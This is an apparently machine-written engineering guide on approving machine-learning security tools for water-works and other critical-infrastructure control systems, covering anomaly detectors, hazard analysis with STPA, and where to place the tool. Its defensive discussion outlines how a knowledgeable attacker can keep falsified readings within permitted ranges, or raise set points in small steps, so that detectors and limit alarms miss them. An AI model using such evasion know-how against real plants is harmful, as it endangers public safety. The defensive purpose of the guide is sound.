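# Assuring machine-learning security tools in the control systems of critical infrastructure

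## Control systems, safety functions and the security tools that learn

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps, substation breakers or railway signals. Attackers can reach much of it over a network, so the companies that run it have begun to buy machine-learning security tools, products whose detections or actions depend on a model fitted to data. Most of these tools look for signs of an attack, and some also act to stop one. The person at the plant who must approve a tool before it goes live needs to know how the plant works, what already protects it, and what the tool does with the data it receives.

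### One control loop, from sensor to pump

A water works might use a pump to fill a storage tank. A sensor measures the water level and sends the measurement to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps, breakers or motors. The PLC compares the measurement with a set point, the level the operator wants, and calculates a command for the pump. The pump speeds up or slows down, the water level changes, and the sensor measures it again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output (the water level) feeds back into the input (the next measurement). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

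Loops also depend on each other. The chlorine dosing loop may take its set point from the pump's flow, so a false level reading changes the pumping first and the dosing soon after.

Operators watch all this on a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen in the control room, which they also use to change set points. A data historian stores the measurements and commands for engineering and reporting, and it is also the obvious source of training data for a security tool. When a measurement leaves its permitted range, the control system raises an alarm, and an operator has to read it and decide what to do. Alarms from a security tool would further divide that operator's attention. Where the pumps and tanks are spread over a region, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system polls each site from a control centre, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example. A single large works more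 often uses a distributed control system (DCS).

Some plants also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate system with its own sensors, logic solver and valves or switches. When it detects a hazardous condition, it brings the process to a safe state, in which the plant can remain without causing harm. If the works stores chlorine gas, an SIS might close the supply valve as soon as a detector measures gas in the store room, whatever the PLC is doing. NIST associates these systems mainly with chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a given water works may not have one.

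An SIS has to act within the process safety time, which is the time between a dangerous failure and the harmful event if nothing intervenes. If the water in a tank is 300 millimetres below overflowing and rises 10 millimetres a minute, that time is 30 minutes, but it is far shorter in other processes.

Engineers used to keep the SIS physically separate from the control system, with no network link between them. Some newer products let the two exchange data, although the safety part must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for an SIS in the process industries. The link is convenient, but an attacker, or a security tool that blocks the wrong message, could affect the safety layer through it. An approver should therefore find out early whether the plant has such a link.

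### The levels of a plant network

Engineers usually draw a plant's network as a stack of levels known as the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

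| Level | In the water works | Examples of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level sensor, pump, valves | None running here; the devices supply training data |
| 1 | PLC | Small pre-trained models, for instance for local anomaly detection |
| 2 | HMI, SCADA or DCS | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Historian and other site-wide systems | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
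| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents; threat detection on OT and office data together |

Firewalls between the levels should allow traffic only between adjacent levels. An office computer at Level 4 should have no direct connection to an HMI at Level 2, and many plants put a buffer network, the demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the office and the plant. A stricter option is a unidirectional gateway, which passes data one way only. If the gateway only lets data out of the plant network, a tool on the office side can read measurements but cannot send commands. CISA prefers arrangements like this, in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant network.

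### Why availability and timing weigh so much

IT staff can disconnect an office laptop they suspect carries malware and do little harm if they are wrong, but disconnecting a PLC may stop the pump it controls or leave the pump running with nobody able to monitor it. For this reason, NIST ranks integrity and availability above confidentiality in OT, and safety above all three.

Control systems differ from office IT in several practical ways that limit what a security tool can do. Control messages have to arrive on time and at regular intervals, so a tool that delays them for inspection can disturb the process even when its verdict is correct. Operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead, so they cannot simply reboot after an update. Equipment stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office IT, and often lacks the memory to run security software. Vendors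 sometimes withdraw support if the owner installs a third party's product. For these reasons, most monitoring tools run outside the control system and analyse a copy of its traffic.

Running the plant by hand is a limited fallback. In a 2026 survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, only 15% said they could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure*, 2026).

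### Safety, security and assurance

Safety and security have different meanings here. CISA uses "safety" to mean physical safety, the concern that a system could injure people or damage property. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems.

Safety and security usually support each other, since an attacker who can rewrite an alarm limit can hurt somebody. They can also conflict. A tool that blocks unfamiliar commands may stop an intruder, but it may also stop an operator who is opening a relief valve for the first time in five years. NIST rejects any security measure that impairs safety. The term "essential function" is useful for deciding what the tool must leave alone. It means a function needed to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the controlled equipment.

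The international standard IEC 61508 defines the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on the average probability that the function fails dangerously when it is needed. For a function in continuous use, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

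| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose that without protection a tank would flood the electrical room once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate this once in 5,000 years. The safety function has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail on no more than one demand in 500. This is a probability of 0.002, which falls in SIL 2.

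The SIL applies to the whole function in a particular plant, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. A vendor who describes software as "SIL 2" leaves out most of that chain. The failure probabilities come from an analysis of how equipment fails, which gives no rate for a person deliberately disabling a shutdown. A high SIL therefore does not show that the function would survive an attack.

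Assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. An assurance case presents those grounds as a written, structured argument with evidence. For a tool that only monitors traffic, one claim might be that it cannot delay a control message, and a wiring diagram and a load test might be enough to support that claim. If the tool can close connections, the approver also needs evidence about what happens when it closes the wrong one. Certificates may not be enough, because CISA notes that the current international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

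### Four kinds of tool

Network anomaly detectors read a copy of the plant network's traffic, usually from a monitoring port on a switch or a passive tap on the cable. They learn which devices communicate with each other, in which protocols, with which commands and how often. They then issue alerts, for example when an engineering laptop writes to the pump's PLC at three in the morning and has never done so before. The method suits OT because machines exchange much the same messages every day, so their traffic is more predictable than office traffic. NIST advises operators to run such a tool in a listening mode first so they can learn what is normal on their own network. Encryption can hide message contents and cause both false alarms and misses.

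Many products combine this with signatures, which are fixed descriptions of known attacks. Signatures involve no learning, so a buyer should ask which of a product's alerts come from them.

Other detectors monitor the process itself, using sensor readings and actuator states from the PLCs or the historian. They score each moment or short window and raise an alarm when the score is too high. If an attacker freezes the tank level on the operator's screen while the pump keeps running, every network message may look ordinary, but the reported level is no longer consistent with the inflow. A process detector can pick up this mismatch, but it can also pick up a stuck sensor, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. The method can detect an attack only after the attack has affected the readings.

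Language-model assistants use large language models (LLMs) to turn the alerts, logs, equipment records and incident notes an analyst gives them into a ranked list, a summary or a suggested next step. They could take over the routine work of sorting alerts. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that just over half of the more than 1,600 security and operations leaders surveyed by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, still sort alerts by hand or by a standard severity score. But developers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same alert can produce different advice on different days, and the models can also produce plausible falsehoods. CISA concludes that operators almost certainly should not let LLMs make safety decisions.

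The remaining tools block or isolate. They receive a message travelling through the network, or an alert from one of the detectors above, and respond with an action such as dropping the message, closing the connection, disabling an account or moving a device onto a quarantine network. A tool's authority level is how much it may do alone, and ranges from observing, through advising and acting after approval, to acting alone within set limits. NIST tells organisations to consider what automated responses could do to the plant before they install an intrusion prevention system. It suggests placing such systems higher up in the network, for instance at the DMZ, where a mistaken block is less likely to affect the process.

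### From normal data to an alarm

Approval of detectors that read process measurements often depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Designs differ, but a common one works as follows.

1. An engineer exports a period of normal operation, with one row for each moment and one column for each sensor or actuator. The software rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a pressure in thousands of pascals does not drown out a level in metres.
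2. The software fits a model to most of the rows and keeps the rest aside for validation.
3. For each new row *x*, the model computes a reconstruction *x̂*, the version of that row that fits the patterns in the normal data. The score is the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *x̂* over all columns.
4. The engineer sets a threshold from the scores of the validation rows. The tool raises an alarm whenever a new score exceeds it.

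Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest model that fits this description. It finds the few directions in which the normal data vary most and discards the rest. It reconstructs a new reading by projecting it onto those directions.

Two columns, pump power and pipe flow, are enough to show the arithmetic. In normal operation the two rise and fall together, so their points on a graph lie close to a diagonal line, and PCA keeps that line. If a new reading has power at 1.0 and flow at 1.2, the nearest point on the line is (1.1, 1.1). Each value differs by 0.1, so the score, which is the sum of the squared differences, is 0.02. If power is 1.0 and flow is −1.0, the nearest point is (0, 0), each value differs by 1, and the score is 2. With a threshold of, say, 0.15, the tool raises an alarm for the second reading, even though each value is only one standard deviation from its average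 and would not trip an ordinary limit on a single sensor.

The same calculation can miss abnormal readings. If both readings climb to 5, far outside anything in the record, the point still lies exactly on the line and the score is 0. Engineers can add a second score for distance along the line, but they should keep the plant's ordinary high and low limits in place either way.

An autoencoder does the same job with a neural network. Half of the network, the encoder, compresses the row into a few numbers, and the other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the row from them. During training, the software adjusts the network's weights until the rebuilt rows match the normal ones as closely as possible. The few numbers in the middle cannot hold everything in the row, so the network keeps the regularities of normal operation and tends to rebuild unusual rows badly. Scoring and the threshold work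 as before. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can follow curved relationships, such as the one between opening and flow in a valve that passes most of its flow in the first third of its travel, but it is harder for an engineer to inspect.

That gain does not always appear. Much of the research uses data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a six-stage test plant in Singapore. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) reports that Kravchik and Shabtai tried both methods on this data. PCA on a sliding window of readings reached a precision of 0.92, meaning that 92% of what it flagged was attack data, and an F1 score of 0.879, which combines precision with the share of attack data that the detector finds. An autoencoder, working on the frequencies in the signals, reached a precision of 0.924 and an F1 score of 0.873. The survey attributes PCA's result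 to the many straight-line relationships between SWaT's sensors and actuators, and another plant may have fewer. It also notes that papers almost never name the version of the dataset they used, so small differences between published scores mean little. A buyer can still reasonably ask a vendor how much better its neural network performs than PCA on the buyer's own data.

*Unsupervised Learning Based Robust Multivariate Intrusion Detection System for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) plots the score from a method related to PCA over time. During one attack on a water tank, the score crossed the threshold once the water rose above its permitted level, then dropped back when the level returned to the permitted range. A competing detector stayed below its threshold throughout. The result favours the new method, but an ordinary high-level alarm might have sounded at about the same time, unless the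 attacker had falsified the reading.

The threshold has to be chosen. *PhaseNet++* (2026), another detector for SWaT, is trained on seven days of normal operation and tested on four further days that include 36 attacks. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, so about one normal window in a hundred will exceed it. If the tool scores a window every second, that is about 860 normal windows a day. The advantage of this rule is that it sets the threshold without using the attacks. In other systems an expert chooses the threshold by judgement, according to *DAICS* (2020), which proposes a way to tune it automatically.

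Any threshold also becomes outdated as the plant changes. *DAICS* gives the examples of a larger tank and a replacement valve that operates differently. After either change, healthy readings no longer match what the model learned, a problem known as drift. The opposite problem, training-data contamination, occurs when an attack is already under way while the historian records the "normal" period, so the model learns the attack as normal.

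### How widely operators use these tools

Most of the adoption figures for 2026 come from companies that sell security products or services, and the figures disagree widely. SANS is a reasonable place to start because it does not sell detection tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that a third of SANS's survey respondents are deploying AI or automation to cope with staff shortages, and that real-time threat and anomaly detection is the most common investment, at 42%. Some of what "AI or automation" covers will involve no learning. In the same survey, dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of incidents, more than any other method, but that figure also does not separate learned detection from signatures.

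A vendor-sponsored survey found a similar figure for detection. Takepoint Research conducted it for Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products, and for the trade outlet Industrial Cyber. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 33.8% of respondents report AI for threat detection and alerting, 31.5% for network monitoring and anomaly detection, and 22.2% for incident response and triage. The headline figure of 87.7% includes everyone using, evaluating, piloting or merely planning AI for OT security. Only 7.9% have deployed it for several functions, and 5.0% have AI agents in production.

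Honeywell, which sells both control systems and security products, reports much higher use of AI. According to Trend's *Honeywell: 99% expect AI to shape OT cybersecurity in next 2-3 years*, 72% of Honeywell's respondents have AI-enabled threat detection and 68% have continuous monitoring with AI. For each use, 23% report autonomous or agentic operation. Different samples and definitions of AI could explain much of the gap with Takepoint. Until someone asks a representative sample the same question, about a third seems a safer guess for detection than 72%. The share of tools that act alone is probably well below the share that only detect.

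The security firm Bridewell surveyed 600 professionals in UK critical infrastructure and found that 36% use AI to automate incident response and 35% to support threat hunting, the search for intruders whom no alert has revealed. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* lists central government and financial services among the sectors, and Professional Security's *AI and critical infrastructure* gives the same percentages. These percentages cover whole organisations, including their office networks. Bridewell's chief executive puts OT five to ten years behind IT, so the share that uses AI to automate response inside a plant is likely to be lower than 36%.

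Change since 2025 is harder to measure. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 15% of respondents now use automation to contain incidents within minutes, up from 10% a year earlier, but that automation may not involve machine learning.

In a separate SANS survey on AI threats, only 18% of respondents were very confident that their OT security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, and another 55% were somewhat confident. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) adds that respondents named a shortage of AI skills and doubts about trusting the technology as the main limits on using it for defence. The 37% in that survey who deploy or pilot AI for automation, production or process control use it to run the plant, so this figure should not be included in a count of security tools. In the Takepoint survey, only 11.9% of respondents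 had formally reviewed which AI decisions could affect the physical process, the safety systems or the running of the plant.

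## Finding the ways a security tool could harm the plant

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm and the safeguards that should prevent each one. A company should do this analysis before buying a security tool, while it can still choose a product with less access, and review it before connecting the tool, when the wiring and settings are final. CISA advises companies to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. It also warns that adding AI to a plant network inevitably creates new failure states, and says the responsible staff should add these to existing safety and incident procedures.

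The analysis needs a process engineer, a control engineer, an operator and a security analyst, because few people understand the whole path from a software fault to a flooded room. For each failure, the team traces that path and names a barrier, meaning anything that would interrupt it. The team also needs to check that the same fault cannot disable the barrier, as it would if the barrier were a high-level alarm on the operator's screen and the fault crashed the screen.

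A security tool can miss an attack, raise a false alarm, take a wrong action, cause an outage or overload, or give an attacker a way in.

### A missed attack

Suppose an attacker raises a pump's set point in small steps and the detector's score stays below its threshold. The operator receives no alert, and the pump keeps filling the tank until it overflows into the electrical room. The same attack would have succeeded without the tool, so the tool makes things worse only if the company has come to rely on it, for instance by dropping a weekly review of set-point changes. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI can overlook safety information that the AI missed and lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

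The plant's ordinary limit alarms are one barrier, but they may not help against a knowledgeable attacker. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) altered normal recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility to imitate attacks at four levels of severity. At the lowest level, the attacker keeps readings at their usual values. At the next, the attacker understands the physics of the process and moves readings away from their usual values but keeps them within the permitted range. Neither attack would trip a limit alarm. Limit alarms help only at the two higher levels, and only when a reading leaves its permitted range. Blakely did not show that each change would damage a plant, so some of these attacks may be harmless in practice.

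A better barrier measures the dangerous condition with its own sensor, such as a float switch near the top of the tank, which responds to the water regardless of the level the PLC reports. The team should also be careful about assuming the tool will achieve the detection rate in its brochure, since the rates Blakely measured on the simulator did not carry over to the real plant.

### A false alarm

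A false alarm can cause harm if somebody acts on it. An operator who reads that an unknown computer is controlling the pump may stop the pump as a precaution. If the tank holds four hours of supply and the investigation takes six, customers will run out of water.

Stopping equipment also carries risks. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, quotes the control-system consultant Joe Weiss, who points out that every shutdown of a nuclear plant challenges the safety systems and leaves some chance that one of them will fail. Stopping and restarting a large water pump can also send pressure surges through the pipes.

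A security tool can also harm the plant by distracting its operators. An operator working through the 860 or so false alarms a day from the detector described earlier could easily miss a real low-chlorine alarm. CISA lists unnecessary downtime and further human error among the effects of alarm errors.

The main barrier is a procedure that requires an independent check before anyone stops equipment because of an alert. CISA suggests training staff to validate AI output against readings from other sensors, such as vibration or voltage, or with their own senses. A company can also send the alerts to a security analyst instead of the operator's alarm list, but this only works if an analyst is on duty at night.

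### A wrong action

When a tool can block messages or isolate devices, its mistakes affect the plant without anybody acting on them. Suppose the tool wrongly quarantines the pump's PLC, which normally sends the flow measurement to the chlorine controller. The last value the controller received was 100 litres a second, so it keeps adding 100 milligrams of chlorine a second, which gives the intended dose of 1 milligram per litre. If the real flow then falls to 50 litres a second, the dose doubles to 2 milligrams per litre.

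The chlorine controller should react when its flow signal stops updating, and a chlorine analyser downstream should raise an alarm. The team has to check that the quarantine would not also cut off the analyser.

Human approval is another barrier. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and warns that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice them. But approval takes time, so it can help only where the process safety time is long enough for a person to understand the situation and decide.

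### An outage or overload caused by the tool

Security software can disrupt a plant even if it classifies every message correctly. It uses processor time, memory and network capacity, and it can crash the computer it runs on. If messages between the control room and a PLC pass through it, its failure can block them.

Network scans are a well-known example. A scan sends messages to every address on a network to see which devices respond, and an old controller may freeze or misbehave when it receives a message its designers did not expect. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (2005), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, describes several cases. During one simple scan, a robotic arm almost three metres long swung through 180 degrees, although its controller had been on standby. In a chip factory, a scan meant only to list the connected devices froze a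 control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. A gas utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours after consultants testing its office network strayed into a part connected to the SCADA system. Sandia did not name the sites, so the details are hard to check.

The barrier here is to run active scans on spare equipment or during an outage, not on a live control network. An approver should ask whether the tool ever sends messages to devices, because some products sold for monitoring also query controllers to build an inventory.

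Ordinary traffic can have the same effect. In August 2006, two water recirculation pumps failed at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, and the reactor shut down. According to Krebs, investigators found that the pump controllers had locked up under a flood of data on the plant's internal control network. A security tool that collects large amounts of data over a control network could contribute to such a flood. CISA gives a hypothetical example of monitoring a generator in which data collection must stay within 80% of the network's bandwidth. A real site would need to find its own limit by testing.

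The CrowdStrike outage shows how a faulty update to a security tool can crash the computers it protects. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection content to customers' Windows machines running its security software. The company's own analysis found that the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, which led the software to read past the end of the memory set aside for the fields. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the affected machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost services, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

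In a waterworks, a similar crash could shut down the operators' screens while the PLCs kept running the pumps to their last set points. Operators would need local control panels, or at least one workstation without the tool. Staged updates would limit how many machines failed at once. Losing the control room can be far worse on a pipeline. Krebs recounts that a computer failure in June 1999 kept control-room technicians from relieving the pressure in a pipeline near Bellingham, Washington. The pipe ruptured, killing three young people and injuring eight others.

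On 7 March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia installed an update on a business computer outside the control network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems, and the update was designed to synchronise data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system, and Unit 2 shut down for 48 hours.

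Krebs writes that the safety systems then mistook missing data for a drop in cooling water, but the plant's own notification, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes a real drop. The reactor lost its feedwater, which replaces the water that boils off, and shut down automatically when the water level fell to 3 inches above the zero mark on the gauge. Two emergency systems started when the level reached 35 inches below zero. It fell to about 60 inches below zero before they restored it. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so about 90 inches of water still covered it. The flow from one emergency system oscillated until operators switched it to manual control.

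The two accounts are compatible if the reset made the control system cut off the feedwater. But the plant filed its notification on the day of the shutdown, while still investigating the cause.

The safety systems worked at Hatch, but an earlier safeguard was missing. Technicians knew that some business and control computers could communicate in both directions, but the company had not yet corrected this. The engineer who installed the update did not know that a restart on one side would force a reset on the other. The company later removed all network connections between the affected servers.

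None of these incidents involved a learned model. CrowdStrike's product does include machine-learning models, but the faulty file contained fixed detection rules. The software at Hatch monitored plant data and had no security purpose, and the failures at Browns Ferry and Bellingham did not come from security tools. The incidents are still relevant because machine-learning tools also need updates, network connections and computers to run on. They do not show how often a learned model would block a legitimate command after the plant had changed. CISA names such risks but describes no incidents.

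### The tool as a way in

A security tool often has access that would be useful to an attacker. It may receive a copy of all the plant's traffic, hold passwords for switches and firewalls, and keep a connection open to its vendor. An attacker who takes over the vendor's update server or the tool's management screen could use that access to reach a PLC. If the tool can block messages, the attacker could also block the operator's commands during an attack. Misleading the model is a separate problem because an attacker can do it without controlling the tool.

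CISA is particularly concerned about AI that adds attack paths that can be reached remotely over the internet. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and a vendor may not disclose every outside connection its product makes. Gathering process measurements and network drawings in one place is also a risk, because they can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack on the equipment.

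The problem is older than machine learning. Krebs describes a 2008 report on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the power company that runs Browns Ferry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found links between the company's internet-connected corporate network and the systems that controlled power production. It also found that firewalls and intrusion detection systems were easy to bypass and failed to record suspicious activity. A company in that position could not rely on its existing security tools as the barrier around a new one.

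The stronger barriers limit what the tool can reach. Vendor staff should connect through the DMZ or a jump host, a controlled computer that all remote sessions must pass through. CISA also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of ordinary users and machines. Before buying a product, a company can ask whether it works on site without a permanent connection to the vendor, and whether the company can switch off the AI features itself.

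### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Working through the five failures one at a time can miss accidents in which every component works as its designers intended. The update at Hatch, for example, synchronised data as it was meant to. Analysts can look for such accidents using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They treat safety as a matter of control and identify how a command could be unsafe even if nothing has broken.

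Many process plants already use an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through the plant drawings and asks what would happen if, say, the flow in each pipe were too high, too low or reversed. Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) argue in *STPA-SafeSec* that traditional methods like this are ill-suited to systems that tightly combine physical processes with information networks. A HAZOP remains useful for the pipes and tanks, and its results can help a team identify the hazards in the first step of STPA.

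An STPA has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, or states of the plant, that could lead to them.
2. It draws the control structure, which shows every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. Operators and managers count as controllers too.
3. For each command, it asks when harm could follow because the controller does not give it, gives it at all, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it for too long.
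4. It works out what could cause each unsafe command, such as a false measurement, a lost message or a controller's mistaken picture of the process.

The team then turns the results into constraints, which are conditions the system must always meet. STPA does not produce a failure probability, so it cannot replace the calculation behind a SIL. It also depends on an accurate drawing. If a team at Hatch had left out the path from the business computer back to the control system, it would probably have missed the hazard.

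The security extension, STPA-Sec, follows similar steps. William Young and Leveson designed it to control the system's vulnerabilities, whereas many security methods begin with a list of threats. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) argues that this is more efficient because controlling one vulnerability may reduce several threats. For example, a rule that the tool may never block a pump's stop command protects against a bad update, a poorly fitted model and a stolen password, as long as the attacker cannot change the rule.

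STPA-Sec did not cover security problems that have no effect on safety, such as the theft of network diagrams. STPA-SafeSec combines the safety and security methods and adds security constraints. It also maps the abstract control diagram onto real components, which is useful for a purchased tool. The team can match a box labelled "blocks commands" to a particular computer with a management port, a set of accounts and an update service, and ask how an attacker might interfere with each.

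For his experiments, Blakely derived nine simulated attacks from control flaws that an STPA of the real facility had identified, using a security extension that treats a compromised sensor or controller as another cause of unsafe commands. Two of the nine could not run on the simulated chemical process because it lacked the necessary equipment. Similarly, a vendor's generic hazard list may not fully match a particular plant.

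### A tool that can block pump commands

Suppose a company wants to install a tool between the control-room server and the PLC that runs a tank's filling pump. The tool drops any command its model scores as too unusual. In STPA terms, the tool is a controller, and its picture of the process is what the model learned from past traffic. The loss to prevent is a flooded electrical room. The hazard is a pump that keeps running when the tank is full. As in the earlier example, the water rises 10 millimetres a minute.

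**The tool could block a command the plant needs.** The level sensor sticks at 60%, so the PLC keeps the pump running. At two in the morning, an operator sees on a camera that the water is 120 millimetres below the overflow and sends a stop command. Operators almost never stop this pump by hand at night, so the tool drops the command. The tank will overflow in 12 minutes, and the nearest technician is 20 minutes away. A float switch wired directly to the pump's motor starter would still stop the pump, because its signal does not pass through the tool or the PLC.

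This hazard is hard to train away, because a record of normal traffic contains few emergency commands.

**Passing a harmful command.** An attacker with a stolen operator password raises the set point from 80% to 99% in the same small steps that operators use. Each message looks ordinary, so the tool lets it through. The tank now has almost no room for a sudden increase in inflow. This resembles one of Blakely's nine attacks, a series of small, infrequent set-point changes that could each be mistaken for an operator's. A maximum set point in the PLC would be a good barrier if changing it requires more than an operator's password.

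**Delaying a command.** Holding the stop command for five seconds lets the water rise by less than a millimetre, which hardly matters here. Timing can matter for other commands, and CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. If the server opens an outlet valve and then starts the pump, a tool that holds the valve command but passes the start command will leave the pump pushing against a closed valve. The PLC should reject the start command until the valve reports that it is open. A delay can also produce duplicates, because a server that receives no reply may resend the command. If the same command switches the pump on and off, the second copy cancels the first.

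The team could write these constraints:

- The tool must not block or delay a command to stop the pump.
- The tool must pass commands in the order it receives them.
- The operator must be told at once when the tool blocks a command, and must have a way to override it.
- Every block must expire after a fixed time unless a person renews it.

The rule about stop commands would let an attacker stop the pump without interference from the tool. In this plant that is probably the better risk to accept, because an overflow can be minutes away, whereas the tank holds several hours of supply. At a pumping station that protects a town from flooding, the opposite choice might be better, so the team has to consider what each command does in its own plant.

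In STPA-SafeSec, the analyst then identifies where these rules are stored and who can change them. If the list of exempt commands is a file on the tool's computer, a security constraint might allow only two named engineers to edit it. The tool should also record every change in a log that an attacker on that computer cannot alter.

A rough calculation can show whether blocking is worthwhile. Suppose the company expects a harmful command once in 20 years and the tool would block 80% of them. The tool prevents 0.04 harmful commands a year. If operators send an urgent command twice a year and the tool wrongly blocks 3% of those, it causes 0.06 dangerous blocks a year. Before counting the other barriers, and assuming the two are equally serious, the tool does more harm than good. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the rate of attacks well. But the calculation shows that the result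 depends heavily on how often the tool wrongly blocks urgent commands, which an error rate averaged over all traffic would hide.

### Placing the tool where it can do less harm

The company could avoid most of these hazards by giving the tool a copy of the traffic and no way to interfere with it. A passive network tap is a device on a cable that copies the signals passing through. A monitoring port on a switch also copies traffic, but a wrong setting might let the tool send messages back, and copying a lot of traffic can burden an old switch. Fitting a tap usually means briefly disconnecting the cable, so engineers should do it during a planned outage.

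A tap protects only the connection it sits on. Adding a one-way gateway closes the return path through that connection, but the tool may still be able to affect the process if it has a second network cable for management or a password for the plant's firewall.

| Failure | Tool in the command path | Passive tap, two-way management link | Passive tap, one-way gateway out of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
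| Missed attack | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| False alarm | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Wrong action | Can block or delay commands directly | Possible if the tool can control a firewall or switch | The tool cannot act; staff may still act on a bad alert |
| Outage or overload | Can cut the command path | Can add traffic through the management link | Alerts stop, but commands continue |
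| Way in | Attacker may reach the PLC | Attacker may use the management link | No return path through the gateway; the exported data can still leak |

Placement does not prevent missed attacks or false alarms, so the barriers against those have to be in the plant and in the operators' procedures. It also cannot protect the plant from another, forgotten route, such as a vendor's modem.

With the push arrangement described earlier, the AI needs no standing access, and the plant can send only the features or summaries the model needs, so a thief has less to steal. Where data continues to the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer with audited staging buffers, which hold the data temporarily so the company can check it. At Hatch, an outward one-way link could have kept supplying data to the business computer while preventing that computer's reset from reaching the plant.

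With this arrangement, the tool can no longer stop an attack by itself, and the vendor cannot use the gateway to log in and repair equipment inside the plant. A passive tool also collects no data on devices that send no traffic past the tap, so the company may need to inspect those by hand. For a slow process with trained staff on site, these limits seem worth accepting to keep the tool from interfering. A company that still wants automatic blocking can ask for it at the boundary with the office network, where NIST suggests placing such systems.

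Before the tool goes live, an engineer should check that the installation matches the drawing. This includes trying to reach a spare PLC on a test network from the tool's side, using the real installation's gateway settings, and then tracing every cable and wireless connection in that installation.

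## Deciding whether the tool counts as safety-related

Once the hazard analysis has shown how a tool could harm the plant, the approver has to decide whether the tool counts as safety-related. Under engineering standards, a system is safety-related if the plant relies on it to reduce a risk, or if its failure could stop a safety function from working. This decision affects how much evidence the company needs, who has to review it and how freely the vendor can update the tool. European law applies a different test, so a tool can be safety-related under engineering standards and still fall outside the law's high-risk category.

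### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

The two main standards are IEC 61508, which suppliers follow when developing products, and IEC 61511, which process plants follow when designing their safety systems (Norwegian University of Science and Technology [NTNU], 2024).

Under both standards, if one system carries safety functions and other functions, all its hardware and software counts as safety-related unless the company can show that the functions are independent, meaning that a failure of the other functions cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. Suppose a vendor offers an anomaly detector that runs on the same controller as the chlorine shut-off. The detector has no safety task, but it could use up the memory the shut-off needs, so the company would have to develop and test it as strictly as the shut-off. Running the detector on a separate computer with a passive tap is usually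 much cheaper.

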